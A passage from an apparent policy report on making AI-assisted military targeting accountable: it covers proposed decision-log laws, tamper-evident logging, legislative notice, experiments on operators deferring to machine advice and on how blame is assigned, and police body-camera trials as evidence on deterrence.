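The committee's text would also create a repository of incidents. Under Kelly's version, staff would have to report when a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Reports of these near misses would help show how often a weapon goes wrong. But the repository is modeled on aviation safety reporting, which relies on people being willing to admit mistakes, and Congress would receive the findings in classified briefings. The repository might reveal a faulty truck detector,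 but it would be a poor way to discipline a captain who ignored the fault.

Enforcement is also weak. Liang noted that the testing office, which would check whether the systems work in realistic conditions, faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

The House committee's bill is sparser and defers more to the Pentagon, but it makes one useful addition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would have to establish or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force.

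None of this was law by early December. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that an attempt to open debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, because 60 were needed. On 3 December, Congress was still considering what to put in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The final version could still keep, narrow or drop the record-keeping duty.

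### Two more years in Geneva

International rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and Russia also resisted binding rules.

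The ICRC has called for binding rules, and Article 36 has campaigned for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states also want regulation or a ban. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026, according to Just Security, so supporters of the November decision are starting late.

The experts' working phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term campaigners prefer. As with the directive, nobody has settled what "appropriate" means. A definition would help, but accountability would also need a duty to keep records and let somebody independent inspect them. Until at least late 2028, any detailed duty of this kind will probably have to come from national rules.

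### What a decision log should contain

Kelly's bill lists three broad kinds of record and leaves the details open. Investigators would need a more specific log to assign responsibility. Suppose targeting software identifies a lorry as an ammunition truck and recommends striking it, the captain approves, and a munition destroys the lorry with a family inside. The table compares what an investigator could learn from each entry in a full log with what the munition's video would show.

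| Entry in the log | What it could establish | What the video shows |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and target profile | Whether the army had tested this version, and who approved its installation | Nothing |
| Inputs, with the time of each | What information the software used and how old it was | One camera's view, which may not be what the software used |
| Confidence score and rejected alternatives | Whether the software treated the lorry as a doubtful match | Nothing, unless the recording includes the display |
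| The captain's screen, including warnings | Whether a report of civilian traffic reached her | What the camera could see, not what she saw |
| Time from recommendation to approval | How long she had the recommendation before accepting it | Usually only the approach and impact |
| Area, duration and permitted targets, and who set them | Whether the munition kept to its limits, and who chose them | Perhaps the place of the strike, but not the limits |
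| Approvals, legal advice and objections | Who accepted the risk and what they knew | Nothing, unless it includes radio traffic |
| Abort commands and the state of the radio link | Whether anyone tried to stop the strike, and could have | At most, that the munition kept going |
| Reported result | What the unit believed it had hit | What was in front of the camera, perhaps including the family |

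The video is far better than the log for the last entry. If the software mistook the lorry for an ammunition truck, the log may record only that the munition destroyed an ammunition truck. The mattresses on the roof appear only in the video. An investigator therefore needs both records, with synchronised clocks, to match what was visible with what the captain knew at that moment.

The confidence score is easy to misread. Suppose the software labels 1,000 vehicles as military, each with a score of 0.9. If about 900 of them are military, the score is accurate. If only 700 are, an officer who relied on it would expect about 100 mistakes and get 300. Much of the fault would then lie with whoever tested the software or chose to field it. The log needs to link each score to test results, or it may only make the officer look careless when the carelessness was in buying the software.

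Approval times are similarly hard to interpret, because a quick approval may come from experience. But if the log shows that the captain accepted 300 recommendations in a row, each within four seconds, she was probably not checking them. Her superiors would also have to explain why nobody noticed or why they gave her so little time.

"Decision logic" is the hardest thing to record, because a neural network does not produce a list of reasons to save. A better option is to preserve the exact software and its inputs so that investigators can run it again. They could remove the mattresses from the image, or add a child beside the road, and see whether the recommendation changes. This would provide some of the evidence about tracking that film of a single strike cannot. But it would test only the software, and the captain might have reacted to the child even if the software did not.

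### Protecting the log from the unit that keeps it

U.S. Department of Defense rules require anti-tamper mechanisms on weapons, but the stated purpose is to guard against interference by unauthorised parties. A decision log also needs protection from authorised people, including the officers whose decisions it records.

Engineers have a standard way to make alterations detectable. The recorder runs each new entry, together with the fingerprint of the previous entry, through a mathematical function that produces a short new fingerprint. If e is the entry, h the fingerprint and H the function, then

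hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If the captain later changes the time at which she received a warning, the fingerprint of that entry changes and no longer matches the ones that follow. She could hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, so the recorder should regularly send its latest fingerprint to an office outside her unit. That office can check the chain later and doesn't see the secret contents until then.

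This would expose later editing, but it would not catch an entry that was false from the start. It also would not help if the unit switched the recorder off, unless the rules treated a missing log as a breach in itself.

Putting a recorder on a munition creates serious security risks. An enemy who recovered an unexploded munition might extract its target profile from the recorder and learn how to disguise a vehicle. A munition that constantly transmitted its log could reveal its position, and the enemy could jam the transmission anyway. Encryption and a small on-board memory would reduce the risk from capture. The military could avoid both risks by keeping the detailed log at the launch station, which would be enough for most questions about the captain because her last decision often comes before launch. It would still be much harder to find out what happened in flight.

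### Telling the legislature

A complete log does little for public accountability if only the chain of command can read it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm who deployed and commanded the system and that somebody had assessed proportionality, and would identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable harm. The government would not have to hand over the underlying classified evidence.

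The United States already has a faster rule for some strikes, which requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 48 hours of sensitive military operations. This category is built around attempts to kill or capture specific people. An autonomous munition that searches for vehicles to attack does not fit it well, because nobody has selected a particular person as the target. The committees also receive quarterly briefings on military cyber operations.

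Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six countries and found that at most one, in the United States, could now lawfully receive the kind of notice they want, and only for covert operations by the intelligence agencies. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has access to secret material, but cannot examine a particular operation unless the prime minister also agrees that it is over. Australian law excludes particular operations altogether. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. These limits exist because governments agreed to share secrets on condition that legislators would not second-guess operations under way.

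Malik and colleagues preferred a version of Canada's law, under which a minister can delay a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and end the delay when the operation ends. They would add a duty to notify at the start. This reasonably answers the objection that disclosure could endanger a mission, because legislators would know that a record existed and could examine it later.

The notice requirement would need some adjustment for ordinary weapons. A brigade might launch a hundred munitions in a day, and a separate notice for each would overwhelm the committee. The committee could more easily handle notice when a commander first authorises a type of weapon for a campaign, followed by notice of any strike that may have killed civilians.

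A government could still send a notice with very little information, so Malik and colleagues would let the committee question, in closed session, the people who conducted the internal review. They reasoned that officials can easily write that they assessed proportionality, but find it harder to keep up a false account under repeated questioning. They acknowledged that nobody had tested this directly, and that legislators tend to avoid such laborious oversight. Legislators who want to see a recording can also withhold money, as Congress did over video of the 2025 boat strikes.

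## Experiments on operators who rely on machines and on who gets blamed

Even a detailed log cannot show whether a captain would have noticed a mistake in the recommendation she approved. Researchers have tested whether people notice such mistakes by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. In a second group of experiments, members of the public read about a wrongful killing and judge who is responsible. The two groups of experiments are connected because an officer who has little chance of catching a machine's mistakes may still be blamed for them.

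### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's military aircraft from the enemy's. Participants learned to check three features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five aircraft with feedback. They then did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

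Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates how much the advice influenced them. Random advice matches a person's own answer about half the time, and few people would change an answer that the advice had just confirmed. Participants therefore probably changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in what people already knew about AI. In their statistical model, people with the least background in AI changed their answer on an AI's advice in 20% of rounds. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpreted this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The 16% estimate is uncertain because few participants knew much about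 AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 got both questions right in a short quiz.

Changing an answer was also often sensible. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, and guessing would have produced an average of 2.5. People who do little better than chance have good reason to take advice, so these switching rates measure reliance on the adviser more than automation bias.

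Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the advice random and the imagined stakes higher. In their simulated drone mission, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

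| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid robot disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, which is closer to what targeting software looks like. People's confidence in their first answer mattered more. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy"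 to "civilian", so they did not simply copy the robot.

Holbrook and colleagues' conclusion that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI goes a little far. After the symbol vanished, participants had only their memory to go on, and online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to an apparently better adviser is reasonable when there is no way to check. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, and Holbrook and colleagues said that their task did not resemble real military procedures.

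But the participants' inability to check is realistic. An officer who sees a name and a confidence score, without the intercepts and images behind them, is in much the same position. She may believe she is deciding, and a log would record a decision, but randomly generated advice could have changed her mind.

### Cadets and senior officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main test they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the aircraft against the guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for age,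 sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. (The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct.)

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether they described it as an AI or a human made almost no difference. The matched civilians responded to neither description.

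Kahn and colleagues thought West Point's training might explain the result, but acknowledged they could not prove it. The army selects its cadets as well as training them. The civilians mostly came from other countries and had done the task in 2022, when people had much less experience of AI. Cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, identifying 77% correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. The adjustments account for some of these differences, but they cannot show what the same cadets would have done without the training.

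A second finding is more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. They wrote that they had counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each should have received it about

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

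times, and the count for cadets covers 516 rounds. It therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. On that count, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI had confirmed it was rejecting good advice. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% probably also cover some rounds in which the AI repeated a participant's own mistake, so both groups would have given way to wrong advice more often than these figures suggest when the AI actually disagreed with them.

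A sound figure for rejected advice would be useful, because distrust can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues gave the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. Horowitz and Kahn cited accidents of the opposite kind in 2003. Errors in the automated tracking and identification used by Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths, as did crews' habit of leaving the automatic settings on.

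The gap between these cadets and Holbrook's participants is large, even allowing for the different ways of counting. This is most likely because the cadets could look at the aircraft and the guide and work out the answer themselves. Whether an officer's approval is a real decision probably depends less on her character than on whether she has the evidence and the time to use it. This supports the lists of conditions for meaningful human control, nearly all of which require the operator to have adequate information.

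*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment on what happens when officers in training get to know their adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command post, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with 4 million.

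When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. About half of the 30 ended up where they had started. Tossell and colleagues did not have a group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the experiment measured persuasion, not error. Still, it is troubling that so many future officers changed a judgement about civilian lives twice in one exercise.

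The human assistant influenced the cadets about as much as the robot did, and West Point's cadets also treated human and machine advisers alike. Officers, who have always relied on analysts, may therefore defer to machines no more than to people. The danger from software comes more from its scale, because one faulty program can give the same bad advice to every headquarters that uses it, while human analysts tend to make different mistakes.

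Research on serving officers has mostly surveyed their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko took this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. However, officers who say they want human control may still accept a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift. If oversight makes them trust a system more, it could also lead them to check it less.

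In all the decision experiments, participants answered only ten or twelve questions or considered a single dilemma, and nobody died if they were wrong. An officer may review hundreds of recommendations, nearly all of them correct, under pressure to keep up. Approval times reported from Gaza were as short as seconds, though this is disputed. Kahn and colleagues cited a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the same is true of targeting software, improving it would reduce its mistakes, but officers would miss a larger share of those that remained.

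The experimenters also did not vary whether participants expected anyone to review their answers, so the results cannot show whether an officer who knows that a log is running will check more carefully.

### Who gets the blame

An officer may also check less carefully if she can blame the software, a worry the Australian Army Research Centre has described. The excuse only helps her if other people accept it.

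Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, ran an experiment using a version of Sparrow's story about surrendering soldiers. General Smith sends an aircraft to bomb a metal factory, but the pilot kills the soldiers instead. Half the participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and half that it was EMEX2, an autonomous AI system. The final sample of 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

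Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but held the machine less responsible than the human pilot. The gap between the average ratings was 0.62 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Still, the machine's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Sparrow had expected people to reject the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants mostly did not.

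Readers held the general more responsible when he sent a machine, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. The average for the pilot and general together did not change significantly, so autonomy seems to have shifted blame without reducing it. But only about 50 people read each version in each country, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in the average.

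That total also includes the machine, which cannot answer questions or go to prison. The total for people alone clearly fell, because the human pilot's large share went to EMEX2 and the general received only part of it. Participants still held the general less responsible than they held Woods for the same bombing. Kneer and Christen noted that this fits a 2022 experiment by Feier and colleagues, which found that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to a person. Philosophers disagree about whether a responsibility gap exists, but the public may create one by giving the machine blame that belongs to somebody else.

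Sparrow's story is an odd guide to real strikes because its pilot commits a deliberate massacre, while most wrongful strikes are mistakes. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments that asked a representative sample of Americans about a mistake that killed civilians. Participants blamed the drone operator less as the machine became more autonomous. Together with Kneer and Christen's result, this suggests that autonomy shifts blame from the operator, partly to the commander and partly to the machine.

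In three studies, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025, *Who's to Blame?*) found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine, and that blaming one reduced the blame for the other. "The software did it" is therefore a fairly good excuse if the public believes that the software was at fault and that the officer followed the rules.

The words used to describe a machine can change who gets blamed. A University of Essex press release, *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), describes experiments by Rael Dawtry and colleagues in which people saw simple machines, such as those in factories, as more blameworthy when the experimenters called them "autonomous robots" instead of "machines". Together with Meier's finding, this means that a defence ministry could reduce the blame on its officers by making a weapon sound more independent than it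 is, though a manufacturer might prefer to call the same weapon a tool.

These experiments provide much less evidence about how people blame the manufacturer. The only people Kneer and Christen asked about were the pilot and the general, and Zwald and colleagues concentrated on the operator. A participant who thought the engineers or the defence minister deserved most of the blame could not say so in Kneer and Christen's questionnaire, and may have assigned some of that blame to the machine instead.

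The results may also not hold everywhere. Kneer and Christen noted that the three countries they studied are all rich, educated democracies. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting risks affected public opinion similarly in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. This similarity is mildly encouraging, but the experiment measured support for the weapons, and people who oppose a weapon may still disagree about whom to blame when it fails.

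### The moral crumple zone

Another danger is that the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely control, which protects the system's reputation and the people who built it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The targeting officer is an obvious candidate for blame. Suppose software recommends a strike on a family's lorry, and the officer approves it without access to the underlying images. Holbrook's experiments suggest that people in her position often follow bad advice. Her name is on the approval, so an inquiry could easily call the strike a human error.

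The surveys give this idea only limited support. If the public treated operators as crumple zones, operators should keep most of the blame as their control shrinks, but Zwald and colleagues found that the blame falls. The idea could still be right if blame falls less than control does. An operator who controls a tenth of the outcome and receives half of the blame is still protecting somebody else. To test this properly, experimenters would have to vary how much the operator could see and change, and let participants also blame the commander, the manufacturer and the government.

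The general in Kneer and Christen's study looks more like a crumple zone. When a machine flies instead of a human pilot, he is the only human left in the story, and participants blame him more. But a survey cannot settle whether they blame him too much. Simpson and Müller would think he deserves the blame, and Sparrow would think he does not.

Survey participants also learn about the killing from a short, neutral story that contains everything they are supposed to know, whereas after a real strike the armed force usually decides what to disclose. If it discloses that the captain approved the strike but keeps the software's test results secret, the public sees a person who broke a norm and a machine with no visible fault. Meier's results imply that people would then blame the captain more and the machine less, so the leniency that participants show operators in experiments would do little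 to protect her.

Investigators and superiors, not the public, decide who loses a command or faces a court, and some of them may have bought the software or set the pace at which the person under investigation had to work. In the aviation accidents that Bo described, professional investigators blamed the pilots. Elish's idea is mainly about what institutions do after a failure, so the records of inquiries are a better test of it than these surveys.

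## Whether cameras change conduct: the theory and the police trials

A camera could change an officer's behaviour in two ways. People who feel watched tend to become self-conscious and act more as others expect, and people who think they will get caught are less likely to break the rules. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, used both ideas to predict that police officers would use less force if they wore cameras. Remembering the camera can be enough to make an officer self-conscious, but she will be deterred only if she believes that somebody will watch the film and act on it.

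### Five links from the recording to the consequences

Footage can make an officer accountable to people outside the military only if a camera records the act, the military keeps the recording, somebody independent reviews it, the military discloses it, and somebody with authority over the officer acts on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cameras record 90% of wrongful strikes and the military keeps 80% of those recordings. An independent reviewer watches half of what the military keeps, the military discloses 30% of what the reviewer has watched, and the authorities act on 20% of the disclosed cases. The chance that a wrongful strike has consequences for the officer is then

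0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.022,

or about 2%. The table shows what that chance would become if one link never failed and the others stayed the same.

| Link | Assumed chance | Overall chance if this link never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 90% | 2.4% |
| Keeping the recording | 80% | 2.7% |
| Independent review | 50% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure | 30% | 7.2% |
| Action | 20% | 10.8% |

With these numbers, perfect recording would achieve almost nothing, whereas tripling disclosure to 90% would triple the overall chance to about 6.5%.

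A commander can discipline an officer internally over film that the public never sees. If commanders acted on 20% of the reviewed recordings, the officer's chance of facing consequences would be 7.2% even without disclosure. But some commanders may act only because the public has seen the film, in which case secrecy would lower the 20% as well.

The links may also depend on one another. A unit that has killed prisoners has a strong reason to get rid of the recording, so the chance of consequences for the worst crimes could be far below the average. A strike that causes a scandal, however, may lead to a review, a public release and a punishment together. Reforming one link can also weaken another, because officers who learn that the military will publish most of its film may record or keep less of it.

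### How being watched can make decisions worse

Even if every link holds, officers may not make better decisions. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat modelled an expert who wants to look competent to a superior. Letting the superior see the decision itself, as well as how it turned out, can backfire, because the expert may ignore useful evidence and do whatever people expect a competent expert to do.

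Prat's abstract numerical example can be applied to officers who decide whether to strike trucks. Half the trucks are military and half are civilian. Half the officers are able, but nobody, including the officers, knows which. An able officer always recognises a military truck but can only guess when the truck is civilian. The other officers guess every time.

Suppose that each officer follows her own judgement, and that her superiors later learn both what she decided and what the truck was. They would then estimate the chance that she is able as follows:

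| Her decision | The truck was military | The truck was civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 1/2 |

An officer never looks worse for striking than for holding fire, and sometimes looks better. She therefore has a reason to strike even when she thinks the truck is civilian, so officers will not keep following their own judgement. In Prat's solution, they all make the same choice whatever they see, and they are right half the time. If their superiors learned only whether each decision was right, officers would do best to trust their own judgement, and they would be right five times in eight.

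If able officers stood out by recognising civilians, career pressure would favour holding fire instead of striking. In this example, the problem disappears if able officers can identify at least three-quarters of the civilian trucks, and seeing the decisions then helps superiors work out who is able.

Prat found that experts have less reason to conform when their superiors are more likely to learn the consequences. Strike footage often shows a vehicle exploding but not who was in it, so a reviewer who watches the video without investigating the deaths may reward officers for decisions that merely look competent.

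The model, though, covers only an expert who cares about nothing but looking competent, and who has no wish to do wrong or to spare anyone. Prat's real-world evidence is also thin. He cited a finding that American pension funds, whose investors question managers closely about their strategy, did worse than mutual funds, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways. His argument is a reason to be careful about judging difficult decisions from film, but it doesn't justify hiding film of a deliberate killing.

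### Rialto and Washington

The closest controlled evidence on whether cameras restrain people who use force comes from the police. The first randomised trial, by Ariel and colleagues, took place in Rialto, a Californian city with 54 frontline officers. Over a year from February 2012, officers wore cameras on 489 of 988 shifts, chosen at random. On those shifts, they had to record nearly every encounter and tell people they were recording.

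Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without them. The difference is large, but the counts are small. The estimated rate without cameras was 2.08 times the rate with them, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.91 to 4.78. That range includes 1, so cameras may have had no effect.

The result for complaints is better known but weaker. Complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it, but two of the three came from shifts with cameras. The comparison between randomly assigned shifts therefore provides no evidence that cameras reduced complaints. Ariel and colleagues suggested that officers carried their better behaviour over into shifts without cameras, since the same people worked both. This is plausible, because recorded uses of force also fell across the department, from 67 to 25.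 But comparing one year with the next cannot separate the effect of cameras from that of anything else that changed, including any change in how officers behaved because researchers were studying them or in how much force they chose to report.

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports a much larger trial in Washington, DC. The researchers randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left another 1,035 without, and officers were supposed to stay in their assigned group. They compared the groups over about seven months in each police district.

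The officers with cameras had an estimated 74 more uses of force and 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers per year than those without. Neither difference was statistically significant. For force, the standard error was 87, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. Yokum and colleagues concluded that the effects of cameras are probably smaller than many people had hoped.

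Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations for finding no effect. Officers may simply have stopped noticing the cameras. Officers without cameras may also have behaved better around colleagues who wore them, since officers from both groups attended about a third of calls together. But in that case force should have fallen in both groups after the cameras arrived, and it did not. Residents' phones and street cameras may already have been filming so much that another camera made no difference. The researchers tested this by looking at force used at night, when other cameras capture less, and again found no effect. Officers also seem to have used the cameras as instructed, each uploading an average of about 665 videos a year.

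### Who controls the switch

In *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers*, Ariel and colleagues combined ten trials covering 2,122 officers in eight police departments. They found that, on average, cameras had no effect on police use of force, but officers wearing them suffered more assaults. One proposed explanation is that cameras made some officers too self-conscious to take control of a situation. Officers may also have been more likely to report assaults they had on film.

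The average for force concealed large differences between departments. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, sorted the trials by how closely officers had followed the instructions to record every encounter from the start:

- In three trials, officers followed the instructions, and the rate of force was 37% lower on camera shifts.
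- In three others, officers left their cameras off on control shifts but chose when to record on camera shifts, and the rate of force was 71% higher on camera shifts.
- In the remaining four, officers ignored the instructions on both kinds of shift, and there was no difference.

The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern they noticed afterwards. But they assigned only the shifts at random. The departments and their officers determined how much choice officers had about recording, so some other feature of three departments could explain the rise. Ariel and colleagues also measured force per arrest. If officers on camera shifts made fewer arrests, the rate would have gone up without any increase in force.

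The finding still suggests that a camera may do little good if the person it is meant to restrain controls the recording. A strict recording rule is not enough either, because officers in Washington recorded consistently and force did not fall.

### What the reviews add

*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, pooled 30 studies, 20 of them randomised. Cameras reduced police use of force by an estimated 6.8%, but the confidence interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise and so included zero. Complaints fell by an estimated 16.6%, with an interval from a 30.0% fall to a 0.7% fall, which narrowly excluded zero.

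Results for force varied between studies more than chance would explain. Force fell by 15.8% where officers had little or no choice about recording and rose by 22.1% where they had a lot of choice. Neither estimate was statistically significant alone, but the overall trend was. In the five studies where officers complied best with the instructions, force fell by a statistically significant 29.2%. The ten trials that Ariel's group had already analysed make up a third of the review's studies, so the review is only partly independent evidence that discretion matters.

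The fall in complaints is hard to interpret. Officers may have become more polite, but members of the public may also have behaved better, or decided not to complain because they thought the film would embarrass them or fail to show what they experienced. Reports of force could mislead in the opposite direction, because officers who know that a recording exists may report minor incidents they would once have left out. This could hide a real fall in the use of force.

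A large trial in New York illustrates how cameras can change what officers report. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Body-Worn Cameras* (2021), officers with cameras reported 38.8% more stops than officers without them, and a smaller share of the reported stops appeared lawful. The researchers thought officers with cameras were making similar stops but were less willing to leave them unreported. Use of force did not fall, though complaints fell by 21.1%. More complete reporting would be useful in a military even if cameras did not prevent bad strikes, because an honest report of a bad strike is often the first thing an investigator needs.

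Smaller trials have sometimes been more encouraging. The National Institute of Justice's *Body-Worn Cameras* (2018) describes a trial of about 400 officers in Las Vegas, in which those with cameras had fewer reports of force and fewer complaints but made more arrests.

Williams and colleagues later re-analysed Lum's data with two additional studies and estimated an average reduction in force of 9.6%. The Council on Criminal Justice attributes the increase over Lum's estimate mainly to a non-randomised study by Kim. Kim compared police departments before and after they adopted cameras, and found 41% fewer killings by officers across more than 1,000 departments and 20% less non-fatal force in New Jersey.

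This design has an advantage over the trials because it includes any effect on officers without cameras and any improvement in supervision that came with the new equipment. But departments choose when to buy cameras, and a department responding to a scandal may change its training and leadership at the same time. Kim's result is a reason not to treat the Washington trial as conclusive, but it cannot show that the cameras themselves saved those lives.

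The evidence has not become much clearer since. AIR (2025), an American research institute, reviewed all kinds of reforms to police use of force. It described earlier reviews as mixed or too narrow and said little data supported any particular policy.

### What the trials changed and what they left alone

The trials mostly compared officers or shifts with cameras to others in the same department without them. Both groups had the same supervisors, complaints procedures and rules on releasing footage. The researchers therefore varied the recording but not the review, disclosure or punishment.

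In the invented example, going from no recording to perfect recording raises the officer's chance of facing consequences from zero to 2.4%. If police officers thought their own chances were about that low, deterrence would give them little reason to change, and the theory would predict a null result. Self-consciousness could still have restrained them, but Washington's results suggest that any such effect was small or wore off.

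This explanation is attractive but unproven, because the trials did not measure how often anyone reviewed or acted on the film. Lum and colleagues noted that research had not addressed whether cameras strengthen police accountability. The Council on Criminal Justice believes cameras work best where departments supervise officers well, investigate misconduct and promptly release film of high-profile incidents. That is a sensible reading of mixed evidence, but no trial had randomly assigned those practices.

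Weaker evidence comes from five studies of departments that had been through an official review or a serious incident. Complaints fell by 38% in those studies, compared with 10% elsewhere. Cameras may help more where there is more misconduct to prevent, or where outsiders are already watching, but the difference could also be due to chance.

### From a police patrol to a strike

The closest military counterpart to a police officer with a body camera is a soldier on foot with a helmet camera, as proposed for Australian special forces. The soldier meets people face to face, makes decisions while being recorded and may be able to switch the camera off, so the police findings about discretion are most relevant here. But a military patrol in a remote valley has fewer outside witnesses than a police patrol in Washington, so a camera might make more difference in the valley if the recording survives.

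A trial of cameras against no cameras would make little sense for a drone crew, because the crew sees the target through a camera and the video exists whether or not anybody wants to use it for accountability. The crew may be unable to turn the recording off, but its superiors decide how long to keep the video, how secret it is and who may watch it. The police trials provide almost no evidence about those decisions.

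A police camera might calm the officer and also the person in front of the officer, which is why Ariel's instructions required officers to announce the recording. Police departments hoped for both effects, but a drone is too far away for the second. People under it usually do not know that it is filming them, and could not calm the situation if they did, so any improvement has to come from the crew and its commanders.

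Complaints were the one outcome that fell fairly consistently in the police studies, but they are much harder to make against a military. A Washington resident can complain to the police department or to an independent local office. A family whose lorry was hit by a missile may not know which country fired it, and may have no safe way to contact that country's military. If nobody complains, the video may never be requested. An army therefore cannot treat few complaints as evidence of good conduct, and would need to select strikes for review without waiting for a complaint.

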